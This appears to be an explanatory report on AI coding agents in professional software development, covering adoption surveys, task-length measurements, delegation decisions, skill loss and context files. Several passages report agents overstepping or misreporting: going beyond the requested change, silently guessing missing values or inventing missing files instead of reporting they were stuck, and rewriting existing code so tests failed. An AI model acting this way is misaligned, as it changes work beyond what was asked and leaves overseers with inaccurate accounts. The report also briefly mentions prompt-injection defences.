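# AI-Assisted Programming in Professional Software Work, and Whether Its Gains Carry Over to Other Industries

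## How a software change is made, and where AI tools enter

AI-assisted programming is the use of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write, change and test software. It spread from 2022 with tools that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. By late 2026, developers do much of this work through coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase (all of a program's source files), edit files, run commands and tests, and revise their work until they judge a task done. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes software as by far the most advanced application of generative AI so far, so people in other industries look to it for signs of what may happen to their own work.

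A requested software change goes through several stages before it reaches users. Writing code is one of them, but much of the effort goes into deciding what the program should do and checking that it does it. A tool that speeds up one stage may do little to speed up the others.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company in New York has a billing program that puts the wrong date on some invoices. A customer who buys something at nine in the evening on 31 March gets an invoice dated 1 April. This happens because the program takes the date from the server's clock, which is set to Coordinated Universal Time, four hours ahead of New York in spring.

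Someone in customer support writes this up as an issue, a description of a task in a shared tracker where the team can discuss what it wants. The discussion matters because the team can't tell from the code whether the invoice should carry the date in New York or the date where the customer lives. The accountants may have a firm view on this.

Once the team agrees, a developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate version of the codebase where they can work without disturbing colleagues. The repair may be only two lines, one to convert the time to New York time and one to take the date. The developer also writes a test, a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. This test creates an invoice at nine in the evening on 31 March and fails unless the invoice is dated 31 March. The developer runs it with all the team's existing tests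 to check whether the repair has broken something else.

Next the developer records the edits as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can undo later. The developer then opens a pull request to submit one or more commits for review. In code review, a person or a program examines the pull request. A colleague who knows the billing system might ask whether payment reminders use the same date, or how the company plans to handle the invoices it has already sent. When the reviewer is satisfied, the team merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main codebase.

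Customers keep the old behaviour until they get the next release, a version of the software delivered to its users. If the repair turns out to misdate invoices from the London office, the team can merge a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one.

### Three generations of tools

The code-hosting platform GitHub launched the first widely adopted AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. It began as an autocomplete tool. The developer opened the right file and typed a comment such as "use New York time", and the tool proposed a line of code to do that. The developer then accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. The developer still had to find the file, decide which date was correct, and do everything from the commit onwards. Developers also began using chatbots after November 2022, but they mostly had to copy code from the chatbot into their own files.

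Starting in early 2025, several tools became synchronous agents, which a developer supervises as they work. The developer now types a request, such as "Invoices created late in the evening are dated the next day. Use New York time and add a test." The agent finds the files, edits them and runs the tests, while the developer watches, approves or rejects the proposed changes, and takes responsibility for adding the approved ones to the codebase.

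Underneath, such an agent has two parts. One is a language model, which only produces text. The other is a surrounding program that gives the model tools and manages the exchange; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the word "scaffold" for it. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text the model works from. For the invoice, the loop might run like this:

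1. The agent reads. It searches the codebase for the code that sets the invoice date, and opens that file and the existing tests.
2. It plans, breaking the request into steps: convert the time, take the date, add a test for a late-evening invoice.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It inspects the result. The new test passes, but an older test of the monthly statement now fails, because that test expected the date on the server's clock.
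6. It revises. It reads the statement code to find out whether statements should use New York time too, changes either the code or the old test, and runs everything again.

A human programmer works in much the same way. But at the sixth step, the failing test alone does not show which choice is right. The old test may contain the same mistake, or another part of the business may depend on the server's date. The agent can decide only from its context, meaning all the information it has when it acts: the request, the code it has read, written rules, and the results of commands. If nobody wrote down that the London office bills in London time, the agent may finish with every test passing even though the London invoices are wrong.

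Asynchronous agents run the same loop without anyone watching. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025, and Demirer and colleagues describe how it works. The developer assigns an issue to the agent, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and adds commits to a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification. They may not see any of the invoice repair until it is complete, and can then merge it, ask for revisions or drop it.

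The two kinds of agent overlap. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two of the most popular agents, work in either mode, and developers choose a mode mostly by the size of the task and how closely they want to follow the agent's work. Researchers also classify the tools differently. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) separates agents in general from the older assistants inside the editor because agents can work without continuous guidance, work across many files, break a requirement into subtasks, and contribute mainly through pull requests. Findings about "agents" in different studies may therefore concern somewhat different sets of tools.

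Demirer and colleagues set out which stages each generation of tools affects. They say a tool augments a stage when the person still does the work but gets more done per hour. It partly automates a stage when a person must review its output before the output is useful, and fully automates the stage when no review is needed. "Projects" here are the separate codebases a developer contributes to.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agent | Asynchronous agent |
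|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Augments | Partly automates | Partly or fully automates |
| Files | No role | Partly automates | Partly or fully automates |
| Commits | No role | Augments | Partly or fully automates |
| Pull requests | No role | Augments | Partly or fully automates |
| Projects | No role | No role | No role |
| Releases | No role | No role | No role |

The table describes how people typically use the tools and is not a measurement. The researchers needed this description for an economic model. Review has no row of its own because the other rows include it, as the human effort that each partly automated stage still requires. Each generation of tools covers stages further down the table, and developers spend more of their day reading changes they did not write. No tool covers the last two rows, which fits the researchers' finding that releases rose far less than code did.

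### How many developers use agents

Most professional developers use coding agents, though surveys differ on how many. The highest figure comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, including agents. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, drew on more than 30,000 responses and found that 66% of respondents who use AI use coding agents. A smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in 2025.

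Some of the spread comes from timing and wording, and some from who answered. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on its site, and that the question about AI changed in 2026. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, including for familiarity with its own products, so its sample is the better guide to developers worldwide. The two samples look different in their use of GitHub Copilot. JetBrains found that 21% of professional developers used it at work, whereas Stack Overflow found that 59% of agent users did, or about 39% of all AI users in that survey.

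Developers who use an agent every day may still write much of their code themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code, while they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% of developers got more than four fifths of their code from agents. The shares vary considerably with the kind of work. Developers who mainly use JavaScript, TypeScript or Go put the agents' share at 54–55%, while those who work in C and C++, common languages for operating systems and devices, still write 38% by hand.

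Most developers also still supervise their agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. In the larger survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to find and fix faults, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer about trust, at 48%, was that respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it; under 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

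### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, the agent is typically several times faster than a person.

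A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

AI models can now finish much longer tasks than before. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

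That is a week of fairly well-defined work, though. The tasks in METR's earlier suite were self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR suggests comparing the agent with a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did poorly on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

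Figures from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, relays OpenAI's own figures from November, which show that its agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

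The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different capability index, and the work people actually delegate may include tasks nobody could complete. Still, a ratio that large would be hard to explain by method alone, and it is consistent with METR's own warning that agents do worse on messier tasks.

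By any of these measures, an agent can probably make the invoice repair. It is short, and a test can check it. The agent could still be wrong about whose date the invoice should carry.

### What there is to judge

Claims about these tools usually concern throughput or error rate. Throughput is the amount of work completed per developer in a given time. It needs a stated unit, because lines of code, pull requests and releases can grow at very different rates. The error rate is the number of errors divided by a stated base, such as per pull request, per line or per month. The choice of base can change the conclusion. If a team goes from 100 pull requests a month to 200, with errors in 2% of them both times, its error rate per pull request stays the same but its errors per month double.

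A team leader with a list of issues like the invoice one has to decide which to give to an agent, what to tell it, and how closely to check its work. These decisions depend on how much more finished software the team gets, how many errors come with it, and how serious the errors are. The company can reissue a misdated invoice, but a wrong drug dose may do permanent harm. Someone who runs a hospital department or a bank's back office also has to judge whether to expect anything like the gains that researchers have measured in programming.

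## Deciding what to hand to the agent and what to keep

A developer who gives the invoice repair to an agent doesn't have to find the right file or type the two lines. They still have to ask the accountants which date they want, write the answer where the agent will see it, read the finished change and decide whether to merge it. When agents handle most issues, these jobs fill the developer's day.

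### How the working day changes

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a survey that developers answered twice. By the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code. On average, developers reported saving time on five of six tasks, with reviewing the exception. They described directing the AI and evaluating its output as a new layer of work.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) observed this shift in an experiment reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* In April and May 2025 they recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used an agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant had 40 minutes for a task with Copilot's autocomplete and chat, and another 40 for a similar task with OpenHands, an open-source agent. The researchers picked tasks that agents had failed to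 solve alone. Participants got 60% of the tasks right with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, although the agent tasks took 27.9 minutes in total, including the agent's running time.

This comparison slightly favors the agent. The researchers counted effort only from when the agent stopped until it started again, so time participants spent watching it work didn't count. The Copilot average is also based on about five correct solutions. The change in what people did is clearer. With Copilot, they set up the software environment and ran the code themselves. With the agent, they mostly asked it to run things, questioned it about its changes and told it what to fix. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Just over half of the participants said they understood Copilot's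 output better than the agent's.

Developers can run other agents while they wait for one to finish. This makes the work harder to follow, and METR (2026) found that it could no longer reliably measure how long each task took developers who work this way. In NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that managing many agents can leave developers with less control over their time.

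Supervising agents is also tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 agent users in August and September 2026. Agents had reduced the workload of 83% of them, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity most often rated this way was understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%). Respondents stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%).

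Developers do not seem to simply do less when agents arrive. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in the other, to remove trends that affect both. Coding effort stayed stable, testing increased somewhat, and pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Agents can draft these descriptions, so developers may not have written all of the extra text.

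Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, tracked 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of Copilot's asynchronous agent. Developers who delegated to the agent did more exploratory work without cutting back on improving what already existed, and they took on roles with more initiative and oversight.

### What makes a task worth delegating

Delegating a task saves time if describing it, checking the result and sometimes redoing the work takes less time on average than doing it by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, 10 minutes to describe and 15 minutes to check. If one result in four is useless and the developer has to do the task by hand, delegating takes an average of 10 + 15 + 0.25 × 60 = 40 minutes, which saves 20.

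If checking takes 40 minutes because the change runs through files the developer doesn't know, the total time rises to 65 minutes and delegating loses time. Delegating also loses time on a ten-minute task that takes five minutes to describe and four to check, since 5 + 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.5 minutes. The sum leaves out whatever the developer does while the agent runs and the harm from errors that get past the check.

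Developers seem to weigh the effort of using an agent against the effort of doing the task themselves. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a fuller account of how people choose which tasks to hand to the agent. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of their work with Claude Code from February and August. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the respondents volunteered and gave their names, so the company warns that they may have exaggerated the benefits. This probably affects their estimates of productivity more than their reasons for choosing tasks.

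In Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. The questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in 20-point bands, so this group may include people who could delegate nothing. The models have improved a lot since then. METR lists Anthropic's later staff surveys on productivity, which covered fewer than 20 people each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and included a 130-person Slack poll for Claude Mythos. The 2025 study is still more informative about how people delegate.

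Very short and very long tasks may be poor fits for an agent. One Anthropic engineer didn't think Claude was worth using for tasks under ten minutes. On long tasks, an agent is more likely to fail, and its work is harder to read. 55% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had trouble reviewing large changes or changes across many files. A team can often split a long task into parts whose output someone can read in one sitting.

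A task also needs to be clear. If the team hasn't decided whose date the invoice should carry, the agent may just pick one. Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate well-defined parts of a project that had few connections to the rest.

Ease of checking probably matters most, because it determines whether the developer will catch a mistake. A test can show whether the invoice date is right, but not whether a new way of storing customer records will still suit the company in two years. Reading the code doesn't fully replace a test, since 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

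A developer's familiarity with the code can be a reason to delegate a change or to keep it. A developer who knows the code well can check the agent's change quickly, but may also be able to write it quickly, and knows things about the codebase that the agent doesn't. In unfamiliar code, the agent may save more time, but the developer may miss more errors. Anthropic's engineers disagreed about which kind of work to delegate. Some used Claude for unfamiliar work as long as it was simple. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, which only an experienced person would have recognised.

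The last consideration is what happens if the work is wrong. Anthropic's staff readily had Claude write throwaway code but tended to make design decisions themselves. The commands an agent runs can also do harm, for example by deleting data, and the finished code may not show it. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

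A team might sort the issues in its billing program like this:

| Issue | Hand it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late-evening invoices carry the next day's date | Yes, once the accountants have chosen the date | It is short and a test can check it |
| A misspelt word on one screen | Usually not | Describing it takes longer than fixing it |
| An outdated date function in 200 files | Yes, in batches | It is repetitive, and existing tests catch many slips |
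| How to refund customers in other currencies | Keep the decision, then delegate the code | The answer depends on the business and is costly to reverse |
| A chart of late payments for one meeting | Yes | An error costs little, and someone can compare the totals with the accounts |
| A fault in payment code that a new colleague needs to learn | The colleague repairs it and asks the AI questions | The team needs another person who knows this code |

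People also keep work for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI over the next one to three years, and placed the answers on a five-level scale: no AI, AI suggestions, AI work that a person must approve, AI decisions that a person can veto, and full automation. In 74% of answers, developers wanted AI to go no further than work that a person must approve. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring and communication, they typically wanted no more than suggestions. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who saw a task as part of who they were, or enjoyed it, were less willing to let AI make the decisions.

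The individual developer mattered more than the type of task, though. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, the type of task and all the attitudes they measured explained about 7% of the variation in answers. Adding the individual developer to the model raised this to 49%. Wu and colleagues, who asked about actual practice, found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2%. One member of a team may therefore supervise an agent closely on a task that another would hardly supervise at all, unless the team agrees on a rule.

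### Work nobody would have done by hand

People do more of a task when it takes less effort. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included interactive charts, documentation, tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. In the transcripts, 8.6% of tasks were small fixes for everyday annoyances.

Time saved is a poor measure of the gain from an agent when developers use it for work they would not have done by hand. Suppose a developer's planned work used to fill a 40-hour week. With an agent it takes 30 hours, and the developer spends the other ten on extras that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, which suggests a threefold gain. But nobody would have spent 80 hours on the extras. If the team values them as much as 20 hours of planned work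 done by hand, the week produced the equivalent of 60 hours of that work, 1.5 times as much as before.

METR found a gap of about this size when it surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR had expected a gap because it thought people were taking on less valuable tasks that AI had made quicker to do. All these figures are respondents' own estimates, and METR suspects that even those of value may be too high. It also guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count the extra tasks when they estimate their gains.

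The extras may still be useful. Tests, for example, could save the team trouble later. A manager who wants to know how much the agents have helped should ask which planned work the team finished sooner and what it would have been willing to pay for the extras.

### Losing track of the code

A developer has to understand code to check an agent's work, and most developers learned to understand code by writing it. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by leaving the coding to it.

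Experiments show that people understand code less well when AI helped them produce it. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 participants, of whom 14 were professional developers and most of the others were students. Each did one task with AI tools and one without, with up to 75 minutes for each. A language model then wrote questions about each participant's own code, such as where it performed a certain step, and the researchers graded the answers. The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without, but the median share of questions answered correctly was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

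Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. This loss is small, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their two robustness checks. But the loss was much larger when master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, a task where AI helped a great deal. Those with AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those without it.

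Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they use AI. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library none of them had used, and let half of them use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a reported difference of 17%, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a person needs to review an agent's code. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

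Participants' scores seemed to depend a great deal on how they used the AI. Four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have chosen the better approaches.

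Anthropic supported this research through a fellowship, and Tamkin works there, so the result went against the company's commercial interest. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke complained that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes them slower and dumber. The experiment can't show that, because it measured what people knew about one library right after using it for at most 35 minutes, when the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could. The assistant was also an older chat model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought about what to ask, but they did not test this.

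*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment with 275 students. Those with AI did better on the exercises but showed no greater learning of concepts or understanding of code than those without, which is a milder result than Shen and Tamkin's.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users on the rosters of two elite international contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI. These results probably differ because some people use AI to add to their practice and others use it to avoid practising.

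Nobody has yet shown that developers in general are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and data from everyday use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn.

Some of Anthropic's engineers doubt that the loss would matter, since most programmers stopped needing to know how to manage a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them. But that comparison isn't very reassuring as long as developers still have to read what an agent writes. They rarely have to read what those newer languages do underneath, because it almost always works.

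In a team, the problem tends to appear when someone asks a question. For example, a reviewer asks why the invoice code converts the time at a certain point, and the developer who submitted it has to ask the agent. Some weeks later the London invoices go wrong, and nobody knows what else depends on that conversion. The developer is still responsible. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, 2026) found that developers felt less comfortable claiming code as their own when AI had done more of it, but were just as willing to accept accountability for it.

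Reviewers may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, they approved more and examined less. They may have become complacent, or the agents' code may have improved. Awan also found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the repositories without agent activity, so agents may not be the cause. However, developers in those repositories could have been using AI in less visible ways.

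Colleagues may also talk to each other less. One Anthropic employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, though about half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed. A senior engineer missed junior colleagues' questions but admitted that the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. Senior staff also used to learn from those questions what their colleagues didn't understand. A team can recover some of this insight by asking developers to explain a change in their own words before it merges.

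## Giving the agent the context it needs

A new developer fixing the invoice date would probably eventually hear from a colleague that the London office bills in London time. An agent has only its context and what its model learned in training. It learns what the team wants from the request. It can search for the relevant code and written conventions, such as which date functions the team uses, and get feedback by running tests and tools. But it can learn an unwritten rule, such as the London one, only if someone tells it.

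### What happens when a fact is missing

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed facts from small projects to see what agents would do. Each project had eight groups of files, and the work on each group depended on one arbitrary value stored in a file. With every value in place, the agents passed all 32 tests. Removing a value typically made exactly the four tests that depended on it fail. It made no visible difference whether a fact was right beside the code the agents were editing or 128,000 characters away.

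The agents often carried on when facts were missing. When all eight values were gone, agents in only 17 of 46 runs reported that they were stuck. Claude Opus did so every time, and GPT-5 never did. In other runs, agents guessed a value or created the missing file.

Nobody could have worked out these values from the rest of the project, whereas real code usually offers some clues. A model can also fill gaps from memory. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to upgrade code that used Pydantic, a popular Python library, without letting them open any files. The models typically passed 53 of 79 tests, but 24 after the researchers renamed the library's functions. A company's private code is more like the renamed library, so tests on well-known open-source projects may overstate how well agents would do at work.

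### How an agent finds the right code

An agent usually looks for the code that handles invoices by searching the text for words such as "invoice" and "date". It then follows function names into other files, and may run a failing test to see which lines appear in the error message.

Agents find much of the code they need this way, but they also read a lot that they don't need. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed to solve 1,136 issues in 66 codebases. *ContextBench* then tested five agents, all using the 2025 model GPT-5, on 500 of these issues. The simplest agent read 61% of the necessary lines on average, and only 30% of the lines it read were necessary. Agents with more elaborate search tools did not do consistently better. The agents also often read the right code but failed to use it in the final change.

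Text searches work badly when the necessary file doesn't resemble the request. In the billing program, the monthly statement may depend on the server's date without mentioning invoices. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) examined cases like this, such as finding the tests related to a change or the cause of an error message. In 27–35% of 287 cases, the agents never opened any of the files they needed. When they did find one, it typically took two or three steps, so a long search may mean the agent needs to be told where to look.

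Once an agent has found the code it must edit, it may need little else. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, took 70 issues whose solutions changed at least two files and told a model which files these were. The model solved 19 issues when it saw the whole files and 25 when it saw little more than the parts to be edited. Adding an outline of the remaining code gave 23. These differences are small, and a repeat of the 25-issue run solved 23, with six issues changing outcome either way. The saving was much clearer. The model read about 94,000 tokens per solved issue with whole files and 19,000 with the shortest version. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which model providers measure and charge for use.)

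The comparison with whole files isn't quite fair, because the shorter versions also showed where to make the edits. The model also couldn't run tests, so an agent that can may need different context. Still, the code itself was hard to replace. In a separate test, a model answered 27 of 45 questions about how some code behaved when given the code, and four when given a plain-English summary instead. A summary by a much stronger model was no more useful than one by a small model.

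Unnecessary text costs more than its length suggests because an agent resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. It may also distract the agent. When Mohammadi and colleagues added irrelevant code to the files that agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in one of six runs, compared with two of three without the added code. Irrelevant text in separate documents did not have this effect, probably because agents could skip it. These results are only suggestive because there were so few runs.

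### What context files do

Many teams keep standing instructions in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every session. The file may describe the project's layout, list the commands for building and testing the program, and set style rules. Companies that make agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 open-source codebases have one.

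In February 2026, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that context files did little to help agents succeed. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which an agent succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. They added 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files.

Files generated by the agents lowered success rates by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. Both drops in success could easily be due to chance. Files written by the developers raised success rates by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Developers' files beat generated ones by a margin that chance alone would produce only about 4% of the time.

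Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, detected no benefit either. Claude Code and Codex worked on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, in 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs with no context and 56% with the file, while Codex succeeded in 59% and 57%. However, an experiment of this size would detect even a true gain of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

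Both studies suggest why the files helped so little. Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews of a codebase did not help agents find the relevant files any sooner. Khatri inspected four tasks that the agents had nearly solved and found mistakes of skill, such as a subtle bug in an otherwise complete change, that no fact in the file would have prevented.

The files did change how agents worked. Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. One of Khatri's projects had a file warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and took about a quarter less time to finish, although this result comes from five tasks.

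Studies disagree on how an instruction file affects an agent's running time and token use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that Lulla and colleagues found an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. Khatri suspects that such differences mostly reflect how each experiment delivered the file. The file's instructions must matter too, since telling the agent to run more tests adds work, while warning it about slow tests can save work.

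These studies measure success by whether code passes tests, but a team usually wants more than that. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team wanted new code to follow a new convention while all its existing code followed the old one. Agents with no guidance used the new convention in 0 of 60 runs. They used it in 38 of 60 when they saw an example and in 59 of 60 when they had a written rule. Yet 238 of the experiment's 240 runs passed the hidden tests, so a benchmark based only on those tests would not have shown the rule's benefit.

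Agents follow one clear rule more reliably than a long list of preferences. In *TellOnce* (2026), agents met 31.6% of the applicable preferences when none were written down, 55.0% when all were, and 70.1% when software turned them into checks that ran while the agent worked.

### Instructions that have gone out of date

An outdated context file can also make an agent's work worse. Mohammadi and colleagues compared agents' coding decisions under a correct written standard, no written standard, and an outdated one. The agents chose the better form 100% of the time with the correct standard, 33% with only existing code to go by, and 0% with the outdated standard.

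In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose context files specified one convention while the existing code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

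Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the information. Agent software passes the context file to the model as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a hostile command in a web page or file can't take over the agent. The same training leads the model to give an outdated line in the context file more authority than the code that has replaced it.

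One remedy is to add a sentence to the developer's personal instruction file telling the agent to follow existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, but the documentation was outdated in all of these projects. In *Precedent or Intent?*, the code was outdated and the rule was new, so the same sentence could lead agents back to the old convention. A team that is changing its conventions should therefore state which rules take priority over existing code.

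AI configuration files are probably often outdated. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed after they were added. A checker found that 23% of another 356 repositories had files referring to code that no longer existed.

### Vague requests and unwritten rules

In both studies, the request itself probably carried most of the context that mattered, so the results may be compatible with the common claim that context decides how well an agent does, even though they seem to contradict it. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 138 new tasks as detailed specifications, because many of the original descriptions were too vague to test. Khatri's agents worked from the descriptions of pull requests that developers had already finished. The results suggest that a general file adds little to a good description of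 the task, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the description is poor.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly with 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The agent received an incomplete request, could question another AI that played the client, and then had to build the software without further help. It succeeded only if the software passed every test of what the client had asked for.

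| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, at 67%. The first column probably makes vague requests look worse than they are, because the tests also required details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, and a real client might have accepted different choices. This is a weaker explanation for the gap between the other two columns, because those agents could ask about anything. Even with complete requirements, the agents failed about a quarter of the tasks, so better context could not have prevented every failure.

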